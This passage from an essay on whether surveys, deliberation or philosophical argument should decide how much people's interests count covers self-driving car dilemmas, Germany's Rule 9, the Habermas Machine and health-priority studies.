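The reply is stronger on wording. Awad and colleagues note that the first two answers include the word "kill" and the third doesn't, which makes the third attractive whatever people think about equality. An equally accurate version of the third would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They regard study 2's wording as halfway between the two, and it reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of this drop may have a different cause, since study 2 used a convenience sample of Americans and study 1 used broader samples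 from two countries. Even so, a harsher wording might reduce support for equality on age from 61.1% to below 50%.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, the website invited users to help the researchers understand their decisions. Those who agreed saw nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users could set it anywhere along that range to show which lives they wanted to save and how much age should matter. Anyone who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. The published results cover 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

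The preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally also appeared on the sliders. On each of these, the answers leaned clearly to one side and equality was not the most common position. But although users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, they wanted equal treatment on the slider for social status. Awad and colleagues suggest that users' choices in the dilemmas reflected an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. For this attribute, they accept Bigman and Gray's main argument.

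Awad and colleagues say that status is the only dimension with a clear gap between the two sets of answers. But equality was also the most common slider position for women against men, fit against unfit characters, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course against swerving. Awad and colleagues take this to confirm that the preferences were weak to begin with, but Bigman and Gray would have predicted the same results. The two teams therefore found much the same thing on gender, fitness and status, and both found majorities or clear leanings towards saving more people. They also came close on legal crossing once Bigman and Gray had changed their wording, which leaves age as the main disagreement.

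The slider results on age are weaker evidence than they appear. The software set each slider's starting position by estimating the user's preference from the dilemmas she had just completed, so a user who had repeatedly saved children found the slider already close to the baby. To express a belief in equality, she had to drag it to an unlabelled midpoint, contradicting her earlier answers. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a wish to appear consistent may have discouraged people from doing this. They note that many users did move the age slider towards the middle, though not far enough to remove the preference.

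Moving one slider out of nine also shows very little about the other eight. Only 190,862 people, about a third of the total, moved the least adjusted slider. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each slider with only the users who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This does not remove the influence of the slider's starting position.

The users were also volunteers who had finished a session and then offered to explain themselves, and people who object to ranking lives had little reason to do either. Bigman and Gray's respondents had not spent several minutes ranking people beforehand, and the first study's samples were closer to the general population, though they came from only two countries.

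Most British and American respondents, then, probably mean it when they say cars should not consider gender, fitness or status. On age, most chose equality under both of Bigman and Gray's wordings, but between a fifth and two fifths still wanted cars to protect the young. That minority is too large to dismiss as an effect of forced choice.

Fewer people choose the milder option of expressing no preference. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a survey in which respondents could answer "no preference" instead of telling the car to swerve or continue. They did so in nearly one in five scenarios, and the researchers found no feature of the scenarios that explained when. The figure may be low because of the mix of scenarios, since many people want to save the larger group. People may also find it easier to endorse equality as a policy than to express no preference about a particular crash.

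### Rule 9 of the German code

In Germany, an official body reached a similar position by argument instead of by survey. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, among them lawyers, philosophers, car industry executives and a Catholic bishop, with a former constitutional judge in the chair. Its report to the transport minister contains 20 rules. Rule 9 covers accidents that a car cannot avoid, and it has four parts:

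- The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

The second and third parts seem to conflict, but the commission's reasoning explains why it wanted both. It started from a 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. But a programmer does not know who the victims will be. If a program reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including those who later die. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination,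 which may harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Christoph Lütge, a commission member who teaches at the Technical University of Munich, draws the same distinction in the university's article *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He says that the passengers on a hijacked plane are identifiable, whereas general programming does not classify its victims beforehand.

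This argument gives a reason to treat age and numbers differently. A car that always spared the young would not reduce everyone's risk equally, because it would shift some of the danger onto the old. A car that spared the larger group might reduce everyone's risk equally, but only if everyone were equally likely to be in the larger group, and people who usually walk alone are less likely to be.

The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, although its own argument implied this. It called any killing by an automated vehicle wrong without exception. But it allowed that a different answer might be right when several lives are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. Its members could not agree on this and asked for further research. Other rules are simpler. Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to property or animals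 if this prevents injury to people.

German law took over only part of Rule 9. According to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the 2021 Autonomous Driving Act forbids a car's accident-avoidance system from weighing human lives by personal characteristics. The act leaves out Rule 9's ban on offsetting victims, but it does not require cars to save the greater number. A 2022 decree added that a car must not put its occupants' lives above those of other people. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the 2021 provisions still govern driverless cars, which may operate only in approved areas.

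Rule 9 shows that a government can require machines to follow a professed principle of equality, but not that the public supports every part of the rule. Kirchmair criticises the law for not addressing the number of lives at stake, partly because surveys find that most people want cars to save as many lives as possible. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6% of respondents wanted this even though they could have chosen equal treatment.

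### What "equal" would mean in a car

A programmer who accepted that everyone counts equally would still have to decide what the car should do. Bigman and Gray observe that a car can treat people equally by ignoring, or failing to detect, their gender, age and class. Paulo and colleagues point out that respondents might just as naturally have taken "equally" to mean a random choice. Equal treatment could also mean giving the same weight to every life, or to every year of life.

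Different people die depending on which of these rules is followed. Suppose a car must hit either two 75-year-olds, who would otherwise live another 10 years each, or one 20-year-old, who would otherwise live another 60. In the first version, the older pair is straight ahead and the younger person is to one side. In the second, their positions are swapped.

| Rule | Older pair straight ahead | Younger person straight ahead |
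|---|---|---|
| Ignore who is there and stay on course | The pair die | The 20-year-old dies |
| Toss a coin | Either, with equal probability | Either, with equal probability |
| Give each life equal weight | The 20-year-old dies | The 20-year-old dies |
| Give each year of life equal weight | The pair die | The pair die |

Any two of the rules disagree in at least one of the two versions. If a car ignores everything about the people in front of it, the result depends on where they happen to be standing. A car that ignores personal features but still counts how many people there are, like the winning car in Bigman and Gray's third study, follows the third rule if it puts numbers before staying on course, and the first rule if it puts staying on course before numbers.

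There is also more than one way to draw lots. A coin toss gives each of the three people a 50% chance of survival, and on average 1.5 of them die. If the car instead picked one of the three at random and spared everyone on that person's side, the pair would survive two times in three. Average deaths would fall to 1.33, and the 20-year-old's chance of survival to one in three. Both lotteries treat people equally in some sense, and more people die on average under either than when each life is given equal weight.

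Some people support deciding by lottery. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* reports a survey of 330 people, who rated random decisions as the most just and morally right, though slightly more of them said they would prefer decisions based on ethical rules. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, discusses a practical reason for random choice. Many people approve of cars that minimise deaths but would not buy one that was certain to sacrifice them, and a car that chose at random would give its owner some chance of surviving.

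Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents probably did not have a lottery in mind. In study 1, 39.7% wanted a car to treat a larger and a smaller group equally. If they meant a coin toss, they were asking for a car that would kill the larger group half the time, yet only 0.3% wanted to save fewer people. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some people assumed equal treatment meant nobody would die. The share wanting equal treatment fell to 17.9% in study 2, where the third answer mentioned killing, which fits that explanation. Study 2 also made it clearer that the car would ignore personal features, but it still did not tell respondents how the car would choose.

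Giving each year of life equal weight is the rule closest to the unweighted sum of QALYs that health economists use by default. Someone who followed it could save a child in every forced choice and still sincerely say that everyone counts the same. Rule 9 would forbid a car from following it, because the car would have to estimate people's ages.

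## The view that only answers given after deliberation count

Bigman and Gray's respondents endorsed equal treatment without hearing that it could mean a coin toss, a car that stays on course, or a car that saves the most years of life. Some might have answered differently if someone had pointed this out. Supporters of deliberation think the same problem affects most survey answers, whether they are choices or stated principles. They see a quick answer as a reaction, and think a judgement should have authority over other people's lives only if the person making it knows the relevant facts and has heard the best reasons against it.

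The political scientist James Fishkin developed the best-known version of this argument. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) explain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that he started from the complaint that respondents to ordinary opinion polls may know little about the question and may never have had to answer anyone who disagrees. Fishkin wants to measure the public's "considered judgement" instead, meaning what people would think if they had a better opportunity to consider the issue.

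Information matters because it corrects mistakes. Respondents in the kidney study ranked patients with skin cancer in remission without knowing those patients' outlook, which a doctor could have explained in a minute. Opposing reasons matter because they make a respondent think about the people her answer would hurt and whether she could defend it to them. Medicine has a similar rule for consent, under which a surgeon can't rely on a signature from a patient who never heard about the risks.

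The patient who hears about the risks of an operation is also the one who has it, but when 60 people deliberate about health priorities, millions who didn't take part have to live with the result. Many of them may still hold the views that the 60 gave up. Revel and Pénigaud describe Fishkin's argument as counterfactual because it appeals to a public that does not exist. They are hopeful about using AI to help groups form judgements, but they would use the results to guide public debate and warn against making them binding.

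### How the procedures work

In a citizens' jury, the organisers recruit a dozen or two members of the public, brief them, and call expert witnesses for them to question. The jurors then discuss the matter and make recommendations, usually with reasons. In *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*, Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues (2020) studied a similar exercise in which 24 citizens spent three weekends considering what Dutch health insurance should cover, using evidence on eight cases.

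Fishkin's own procedure, the deliberative poll, keeps more of the ordinary survey:

1. The organisers draw a sample that resembles the population and ask it a set of questions.
2. The participants read briefing papers and put questions to experts.
3. They discuss the issue in small groups, each with a moderator.
4. They answer the original questions again.

The participants never have to agree, because each one fills in the second questionnaire alone. The result is the second set of answers and how they differ from the first. The deliberative poll is easy to combine with the instruments health economists use, since a person trade-off could serve as the questionnaire. But using a questionnaire also means that the organisers decide in advance which options people can choose, a limitation that Revel and Pénigaud think the deliberative poll shares with ordinary polls.

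The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built, does away with the preset options. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people in Britain, who dealt with each question in roughly 15 minutes:

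1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election among them.
4. The members rank the drafts that do best, and a real count of their rankings picks a winner.
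5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement.
6. The system drafts new statements in the light of the criticisms, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The election's voting rule prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. Members never talk to each other directly, so the machine works like a mediator who meets each party in a separate room.

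To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and had one person in each write a statement for the other five. These writers were trained and promised a bonus. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In other groups, about two thirds preferred the revised statement to the first one. In a further experiment, people who had written criticisms preferred statements that took the criticisms into account over statements that ignored them, which showed that they didn't prefer revised statements just because they had put more work into them. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people simply read each other's opinions.

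The questions in these experiments concerned British public policy, not how much one person's interests should count against another's. The machine also produces a paragraph, not a number. A group might unanimously endorse a statement that children deserve some priority as long as adults are not neglected, but that statement would not specify how much priority, and neither would an answer to an attitude question. To find out whether deliberation changes how people rank each other, experimenters need to ask about ranking directly.

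### Ten groups in York

In the 1990s, British health authorities were instructed to listen to the public, and some had begun holding citizens' juries, which cost up to £20,000 each. Hardly anyone had checked whether discussion changed people's minds. *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting* (Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson, 1999) examined this question with patients of two general practices in York. The researchers wrote to 1,000 patients and invited 72 of the 207 who were willing to take part. Sixty came, and they met in ten groups of five to seven for two sessions of about two hours, a fortnight apart.

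Participants filled in a questionnaire near the start of the first session and answered some of its questions again at the end of the second. For one question, they indicated whether people with each of 21 characteristics, such as being young, being disabled or smoking, should get more priority than others, less, or the same. Between the two rounds of questions, the groups discussed their answers and worked through hypothetical choices between patients. The moderators made sure everyone had a chance to speak but provided no new information.

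At first, about half the participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. Roughly as many wanted to give higher priority to children, the elderly and people with disabilities. Most individual answers stayed the same, but 105 changed from higher or lower priority to the same priority, and only 17 changed in the other direction. The shift towards equality was clearest for smokers, drinkers and drug users. The number of people who gave everyone the same priority on all 21 characteristics rose from six to 11.

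This is a large imbalance, but it doesn't mean that participants came to reject blame as a reason for giving people less care. In response to a separate question about people who are largely responsible for their own illness, 17 participants wanted to give them lower priority before the discussions, and 21 did afterwards. Nine people had moved from equal to lower priority, and six had moved the other way. Discussion seems to have made participants less willing to apply the principle to smokers and drinkers, but not to have weakened their support for the principle itself. They may have become less sure that smokers are to blame for their illnesses.

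Nor did discussion remove self-interest. At the end, 38% of the non-smokers wanted to give smokers lower priority, compared with 13% of the smokers.

The study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, and survey answers can change over a fortnight anyway. Abelson, Eyles and colleagues (2003) did use a controlled design in *Does deliberation make a difference?*, giving participants different amounts of deliberation in an exercise on a community's health goals. They found that more deliberation can make people more willing to change their views, but can also entrench the views they started with.

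### Twelve reasons on a screen

A much larger experiment randomly assigned people to reflect or not. Denburg, Ungar and colleagues (2020), in *Does moral reasoning influence public values for health care priority setting?*, asked 1,556 Canadian adults to advise a health official who could fund a treatment either for children, aged 10 on average, or for adults, aged 40 on average. Each respondent considered five cases and answered on a scale from −5 (full support for the children) to +5 (full support for the adults), with zero meaning no preference.

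Before each case, 773 of the respondents also read a list of 12 principles and picked the three that mattered most to their decision. Each principle came with a sentence or two supporting it. One was that younger patients should have a chance of a full life, another that people of 40 may have families who rely on them, and another that all patients deserve equal access to care. The other 783 respondents went straight to the cases.

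Denburg and colleagues expected the exercise to strengthen support for children. Several of the principles, such as protecting the vulnerable, seemed to give respondents good reasons for a preference that they already had. The opposite happened:

| Case | Average score without the exercise | Average score with the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | −2.01 | −1.11 |
| Cancer | −1.77 | −0.83 |
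| Chronic blood disease | Favoured children | No clear preference |
| Liver transplant | Favoured children | No clear preference |
| Palliative care | Favoured children | No clear preference |

After the exercise, the average respondent still favoured children in the cancer and eating disorder cases, where children stood to gain many more years from treatment than adults. In the blood disease and transplant cases, where the gain was the same for both, the average respondent favoured neither group. Someone who counted every year of life equally would answer the same way. Without the exercise, respondents also favoured children when the gains were equal, which is closer to giving weight to age itself. The exercise seems to have removed most of that weight.

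It is harder to say why. "Treat everyone equally" was the most popular principle in four of the five cases, and more than half of respondents picked it in all five. The list may have reminded people of a conviction they really held. But Denburg and colleagues suggest a "retreat to equality in the face of difficult choices". Someone who has just read 12 conflicting principles may move the slider to the middle because she no longer knows what she thinks. Some respondents may have taken zero to mean dividing the money, although the instructions ruled this out. The researchers did not measure how long people spent on the principles, so they cannot tell who thought about them and who clicked on three at random.

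Answers also varied less among those who did the exercise. This could be because more of them agreed with a principle, or because more of them had given up on the question.

### A few more seconds to choose

Having more time to answer is a far weaker form of reflection. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) describes seven studies of self-driving cars. Some participants were told to choose within five seconds, while others had 30 or 60 seconds. No one received new information or heard arguments.

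In the first study, the car had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. Participants sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time when they had to hurry and 36.5% when they did not. The researchers interpret the increase as a move towards indifference between the two lives. It might also mean that more people came to prefer the passenger.

A later study put two passengers in the car. It also asked participants to imagine themselves as the pedestrian, a passenger or an observer.

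| Imagined position | Sacrificed the pedestrian, five seconds | Sacrificed the pedestrian, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4.3% | 60.0% |
| Passenger | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Observer | 26.4% | 42.2% |

Those who imagined themselves as the pedestrian changed most, becoming more willing to sacrifice themselves. But each figure comes from only about 50 people, and the researchers excluded everyone in the slower groups who answered within seven seconds, so the comparison is partly between hasty and careful people. The final study, in which 128 people each made 84 decisions in a Danish laboratory, avoided this problem by excluding nobody. Observers sacrificed pedestrians 39% of the time under time pressure and 50% with more time. Those imagining themselves as pedestrians did so 32% and 43% of the time.

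Time to think therefore weakened a reflex to protect pedestrians, and probably made people pay more attention to how many people were at risk. There is less evidence that it changed how they ranked people by age. Online, replacing one of the two adult passengers with a child did not clearly change participants' choices, though participants in the laboratory tended to spare groups that included a child.

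### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The smokers in York still thought like smokers after two meetings. One way to deal with this is to keep people from knowing how a decision would affect them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Experimenters imitate the veil by asking people to imagine they are equally likely to be anyone the decision affects.

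During the first wave of COVID-19, American researchers tried this on the question of who should get a hospital's last ventilator. In their scenario, staff are already preparing a 65-year-old man for the machine when a 25-year-old arrives. Either would live to 80 if treated. All participants judged whether giving the ventilator to the younger patient would be acceptable, but some first had to imagine a 50% chance of being each patient and say what they would want for themselves.

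Someone behind this veil can work out how many more years she would expect to live under each rule:

ventilator to the younger patient: ½ × 55 + ½ × 0 = 27.5 years

ventilator to the first to arrive: ½ × 0 + ½ × 15 = 7.5 years

About three quarters of those who did the exercise wanted the ventilator to go to the younger patient. The exercise then influenced their moral judgements. Among 414 participants, 66% of those who had done it approved of treating the younger patient, compared with 53% of the others. In a repeat with 1,256 participants, the figures were 61% and 53%. The effect was largest among people aged 60 or over, whose approval rose from 33% to 62%, though there were only 110 of them. Older people who hadn't done the exercise were much less willing than younger ones to favour the young, but there was no clear difference between age groups among those who had.

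This is good evidence that the veil can reduce self-interest. But the veil also moved people towards favouring the young, whereas Denburg and colleagues' list of principles moved them away from it. Officials could therefore use the veil to seek public support for giving priority to young patients, or the list to seek support for equal treatment, and in either case truthfully say that the public had reflected.

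The arithmetic explains part of the difference. If a person has an equal chance of being any of n patients, and patient i would gain qᵢ years, her expected gain is:

(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) ÷ n

Whatever maximises a person's expected years also maximises the unweighted sum of years. So if people behind the veil try to maximise their own expected years, they will count every year equally, whoever gets it. The economist John Harsanyi expected people to reason in roughly this way. The veil cannot show what weights such people would put on patients, because the equal probabilities have already set every weight to 1.

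Rawls, unlike Harsanyi, thought that people behind the veil would guard against ending up in the worst position, and so would put the worst-off first. The ventilator case is not evidence for one view over the other, because both favor saving the younger patient, who faces the worst outcome, dying at 25, and also has the most years to gain.

A set of experiments at DeepMind did separate the two predictions. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for a game in which four players harvest trees from fields of different quality, with a small bonus for each tree. An AI assistant can either collect as many trees as possible by working in the richest fields, or help the players with the poorest ones. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before learning which field they had, and others chose it afterwards.

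Participants behind the veil more often told the assistant to help the worst-off. In the two largest studies, the odds of choosing this were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil as without it. Two smaller studies found larger but much less certain effects. References to fairness in participants' explanations predicted their choices far better than their attitudes to risk did. This suggests they were not just protecting themselves in case they turned out to be among the worst-off.

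The researchers also tested whether people would stand by their choices. After the round, participants learned of a new field and said which principle they would choose next time. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off then drew a field that put them at a disadvantage under that principle. Of those who had originally chosen behind the veil, 66% stuck with their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. This is the closest these experiments come to what Fishkin wants, a judgement that people still accept after they learn what they will lose by it. There was no such gap among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest. Once that choice worked against them, only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil repeated it, about the same as the 33% of those who had known their position.

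The result may have depended on the wording, however. In most of the studies, the principle for helping the poor was labelled as collecting trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged". In the fifth, the researchers showed participants only charts and called the options Principle A and Principle B. The veil then had no clear effect on the choice. With just 235 participants, that study could easily have missed a modest effect, but the word "disadvantaged" may also partly explain the effect in the others.

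A different kind of veil appears to have weakened support for the young. Denburg and colleagues describe earlier work by Erik Nord and others, who asked some respondents to think as people who might one day need the treatment and others to think as health administrators. Those thinking as administrators favoured younger patients more. Nord attributed this to emotional distance. Another possible reason is that adults thinking about their own future needs know they will never be children again, so this veil hides their future illnesses but not their age.

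### Pressure, steering and small samples

Critics of deliberation worry that when people discuss an issue face to face, confident speakers may dominate, others may say what they think the group wants to hear, and some may exaggerate their views to pull the outcome towards them. Tessler and his colleagues list these problems as reasons for building the Habermas Machine. They add that research on citizens' assemblies has found outcomes ranging from convergence to polarisation.

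Good moderation seems to help. *Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities* studied 47 groups in Michigan, with 519 members from communities that health research tends to neglect, and found that participation was well distributed. In York, the people who changed their minds were spread evenly across the ten groups, which would be surprising if a few forceful members had caused the changes. Denburg's respondents moved towards equality while sitting alone at a screen, so group pressure cannot fully explain that shift.

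These findings do less to rule out the suspicion that the organisers steer the result. The same two researchers moderated all ten groups in York. If they had subtly encouraged participants to treat patients equally, the effect would have been much the same in every group, and comparing the groups would not have exposed it. Participants may also have guessed that it looked better to be kind to smokers. The organisers' influence is visible in the other experiments, where they chose Denburg's 12 principles and decided that the ventilator exercise should spell out the years at stake.

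An AI mediator does not remove this influence. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Palomo Hernández that a system's training data, target and method of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe one of these choices in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. In an earlier version of the machine, they and their colleagues tried rules that ranged from weighting every participant's preference equally to considering only the most dissatisfied participant. The later version at first represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, but gave minorities extra weight after processing the criticisms. Anyone using such a system to find out how much different people's interests should count would first have to decide how to weight the participants' opinions.

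Whether deliberation should aim for agreement is also disputed. The same 2026 summary reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Searching for the statement most people will endorse can favour statements that avoid the point on which they disagree. When the question is how much weight each person's interests should get, that point may be the weight itself. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* praises the experiment's results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Members of a Habermas Machine group never meet, so an elderly participant who thinks her life counts for as much as a child's doesn't have to say so to a parent in person, and the parent doesn't have to reply.

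Most panels are small partly because of the method. Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between wide participation, political equality and deliberation. A mass vote achieves the first two but involves little deliberation. An online forum can have many participants and real argument, but the loudest and best organised have more influence. A deliberative poll treats its members equally and gives them time to think, but it has few members. They are also unusual in being willing to come. In York, nearly four fifths of the patients invited did not accept.

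AI can speed up the mediator's work, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would make it possible to include many more people, but the main argument for deliberation would no longer apply unless the people represented also heard the reasons and could change their minds.

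### Whether panels agree on weights

If deliberation brings out a considered judgement that people really have, separate panels should reach similar conclusions on the same question. The ten York groups are encouraging, since their members' views changed in the same general direction. But they came from one city, had the same moderators and followed the same agenda. A much better test would give one question to several panels with different organisers and briefing papers, and none of the experiments on ranking people did this.

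Britain's NICE, which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, had a standing panel of 30 members of the public called the Citizens Council. In 2003 the council concluded that NICE should not value health more highly in some age groups than in others, or take account of the social roles people have at different ages. It allowed age to matter where it indicates how much a patient will benefit or what risks the patient faces. Five years later the council, whose membership had changed, discussed when NICE might pay more than its usual limit for a treatment. Most members accepted that it might do so when the patients were children. The two questions were different, and the answers can be reconciled with some effort. Still, a government asking whether deliberating citizens would give children extra weight could have found support for either answer in the council's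 conclusions.

Other panels have dealt with broader questions, with varying success. Participants in *Swiss-CHAT*, an exercise on health insurance coverage, agreed on a set of priorities, cutting treatments with little proven value, mostly to pay for more long-term care. A pilot study in *Reasoning in the valuation of health‐related quality of life* asked members of the public to agree on the value of different states of health, but they did not. People seem to agree more easily on what to fund than on the numbers behind the decision. They may not need to agree on either to accept the outcome. *Solidarity and cost management* mentions American research in which deliberation made participants more willing to abide by a group's decision even when they had chosen differently.

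Public consultation has influenced at least one set of weights used to allocate kidneys. According to the 2026 article by Tessler and colleagues, an American allocation plan drew objections in the early 2000s, including that it was unfair to elderly people. Many rounds of consultation with patients, experts and the public led to an algorithm that weighs ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. This shows that people who disagree about whose claim is stronger can settle on a formula. However, the process took 20 years, and many of those involved were patients and professionals with a stake in the outcome, not a sample of the public.

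People who think at length about weights often reject them. Sellars, Coast and colleagues (2025), in *Blanket rules just don’t work*, interviewed 30 Australians, ten of them aged 15 to 17, about whether health gains for children should count for more when the government decides which treatments to subsidise. All had first completed a survey that introduced the arguments. Almost two thirds opposed numerical weights of any kind. About half thought that being young was morally relevant, but most of these wanted a committee to consider it case by case. Many thought other claims were stronger, especially those of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. One 17-year-old said she would rather be ill herself than have her parent fall ill, because her parent provided for her and kept her safe.

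The interviewer had explained that Australia's committees already decide case by case, without fixed weights, so the participants may have been endorsing what they had just heard. Their answer also doesn't settle how to weigh one patient against another, which a committee deciding case by case still has to do, even if it never writes down a number. Still, the participants had thought about weights and objected that a fixed rule would miss what matters in individual cases.

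Dolan and colleagues found a similar reluctance in York. Before the discussions, most participants wanted the public to have more say in setting health priorities and managers to have less. By the end of the second meeting, fewer of them wanted either change.

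## The view that no survey can settle whose interests count

The York participants who stopped wanting the public to have more say may simply have gained respect for a difficult job. Several philosophers have a more general reason to doubt that surveys can settle whose interests should count for more. A survey shows what people believe about this, but these philosophers think that deciding whether those beliefs are right requires a moral argument. Their objection would apply even if the public were well informed, had deliberated for months and agreed on everything.

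### Majorities and moral truth

If 90% of people in a country, asked by the best available method, gave a landowner twice the weight of a labourer, we would learn what people there think, but nothing about how much labourers matter. The same applies to results we find more attractive. If children should have priority over adults, the reason must be something about children, such as how much life they stand to lose, and that reason would be just as good if most people had never noticed it.

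The moral philosopher John Harris attacked the Moral Machine along these lines. According to Paulo and colleagues, he called the project useless and compared it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. He also thought it misunderstood public morality, which he said develops slowly and often painfully through history, literature and personal experience, whereas the website collected instant reactions from people who might as well have been playing a computer game.

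*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which cites the Moral Machine in a footnote, argues that we cannot work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, concludes that an AI system cannot become ethical merely by learning from people's existing choices. A larger dataset would not help, since it would only describe the same beliefs more accurately.

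Supporters of surveys sometimes argue that a crowd is wiser than its members because their errors cancel out. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this argument needs a standard for "wiser". Using the crowd's own opinion as the standard makes the argument circular. If the standard comes from elsewhere, such as a theory of welfare, then the moral justification comes from that theory, and the crowd is at most a convenient way of applying it.

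Paulo and colleagues have a better reply to Harris, which is that majorities can be wrong, but so can individuals, including moral philosophers. They cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to how cases are ordered and worded. A government that distrusts the public therefore has little reason to expect better intuitions from a panel of philosophers. But this doesn't make the majority right, and philosophers can offer reasons that other people can check.

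Harris's comparison also assumes that moral facts, like the shape of the earth, do not depend on what anyone thinks. Moral relativists deny this and hold that moral judgements are true or false relative to the beliefs and practices of a person or group. Paulo and colleagues observe that such a theory would make public opinion easier to defend as a guide. But a relativist would still have to say which group's beliefs matter, and whether people express them through forced choices or through the principles they profess. If the majority's current opinion always determines what is right, anyone who argued against a popular prejudice was wrong until enough people agreed.

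Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, replies that he and his colleagues never meant to use a poll to settle what cars ought to do. He thought it unfortunate that German citizens had no chance to express their preferences when the experts on their country's ethics commission disagreed. This is a reasonable defence of collecting the data, but it does not cover the voting system that some of his colleagues built from them, which uses averaged preferences to decide who dies.

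### Legitimacy and reflective equilibrium

Public opinion may help make a policy legitimate even if it cannot make a weight correct. A policy is legitimate in this sense when people have good reason to accept it because of how it was made, even if they think it mistaken. For example, voters who lose an argument over tax rates still pay the new rate. Similarly, Gabriel thinks that because people disagree deeply about morality, AI developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the one true moral theory.

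This gives governments a strong reason to find out what the public thinks, but a weaker one to let a survey set the weights. Elections are legitimate partly because voters know what they are voting for, almost every adult may take part, and the losers can try again in a few years. The Moral Machine's visitors volunteered for an online experiment, and people who disliked the resulting weights had no way to vote them out. A legislature that studied the results, debated them and passed a law would have a much better claim to people's obedience, whatever weights it chose.

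Opinion can also serve as evidence in the search for reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for a state in which a person's general principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together. To reach it, she looks for conflicts between the two and revises whichever she finds less credible. She may have to do this many times, and any principle or judgement can be revised.

*The Intensive Care Lifeboat* provides material for such an exercise. Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016) asked 109 people, mostly Americans, which of two newborn babies should get the last intensive care bed, with the option of tossing a coin. When one baby had a 60% chance of survival and the other 20%, 93% chose the baby with the better chance. But when one would live for 40 years and the other for 41, two thirds chose the coin toss.

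The principle that doctors should always do the most good fits the first result and conflicts with the second. Someone seeking equilibrium could respond in at least three ways:

- She could amend the principle, so that a small difference in benefit does not justify denying someone an equal chance.
- She could reject the judgement, because a year of life is valuable and the coin throws it away half the time.
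- She could explain the judgement away. As Arora and colleagues suggest, respondents may have doubted that doctors can predict a baby's lifespan so precisely.

None of these steps involves counting votes. A judgement that nearly everyone shares may rest on a misunderstanding, and an unusual one may expose a flaw in a popular principle. Arora and colleagues accept that public views "do not resolve ethical questions", but consider them relevant to both reflective equilibrium and democratic legitimacy. The political philosopher David Miller gives public opinion a larger role, holding that a theory of justice must be judged partly by how well it matches everyday beliefs about justice. However, people who share a prejudice may reach an equilibrium that merely makes the prejudice consistent with their other beliefs.

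### Which preferences should count

We could also defend counting people's answers by treating them as wishes, which matter because the people who hold them would be pleased to see them fulfilled. Utilitarians who want to satisfy as many preferences as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones, have a reason to count wishes whatever their content. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews the problems this causes.

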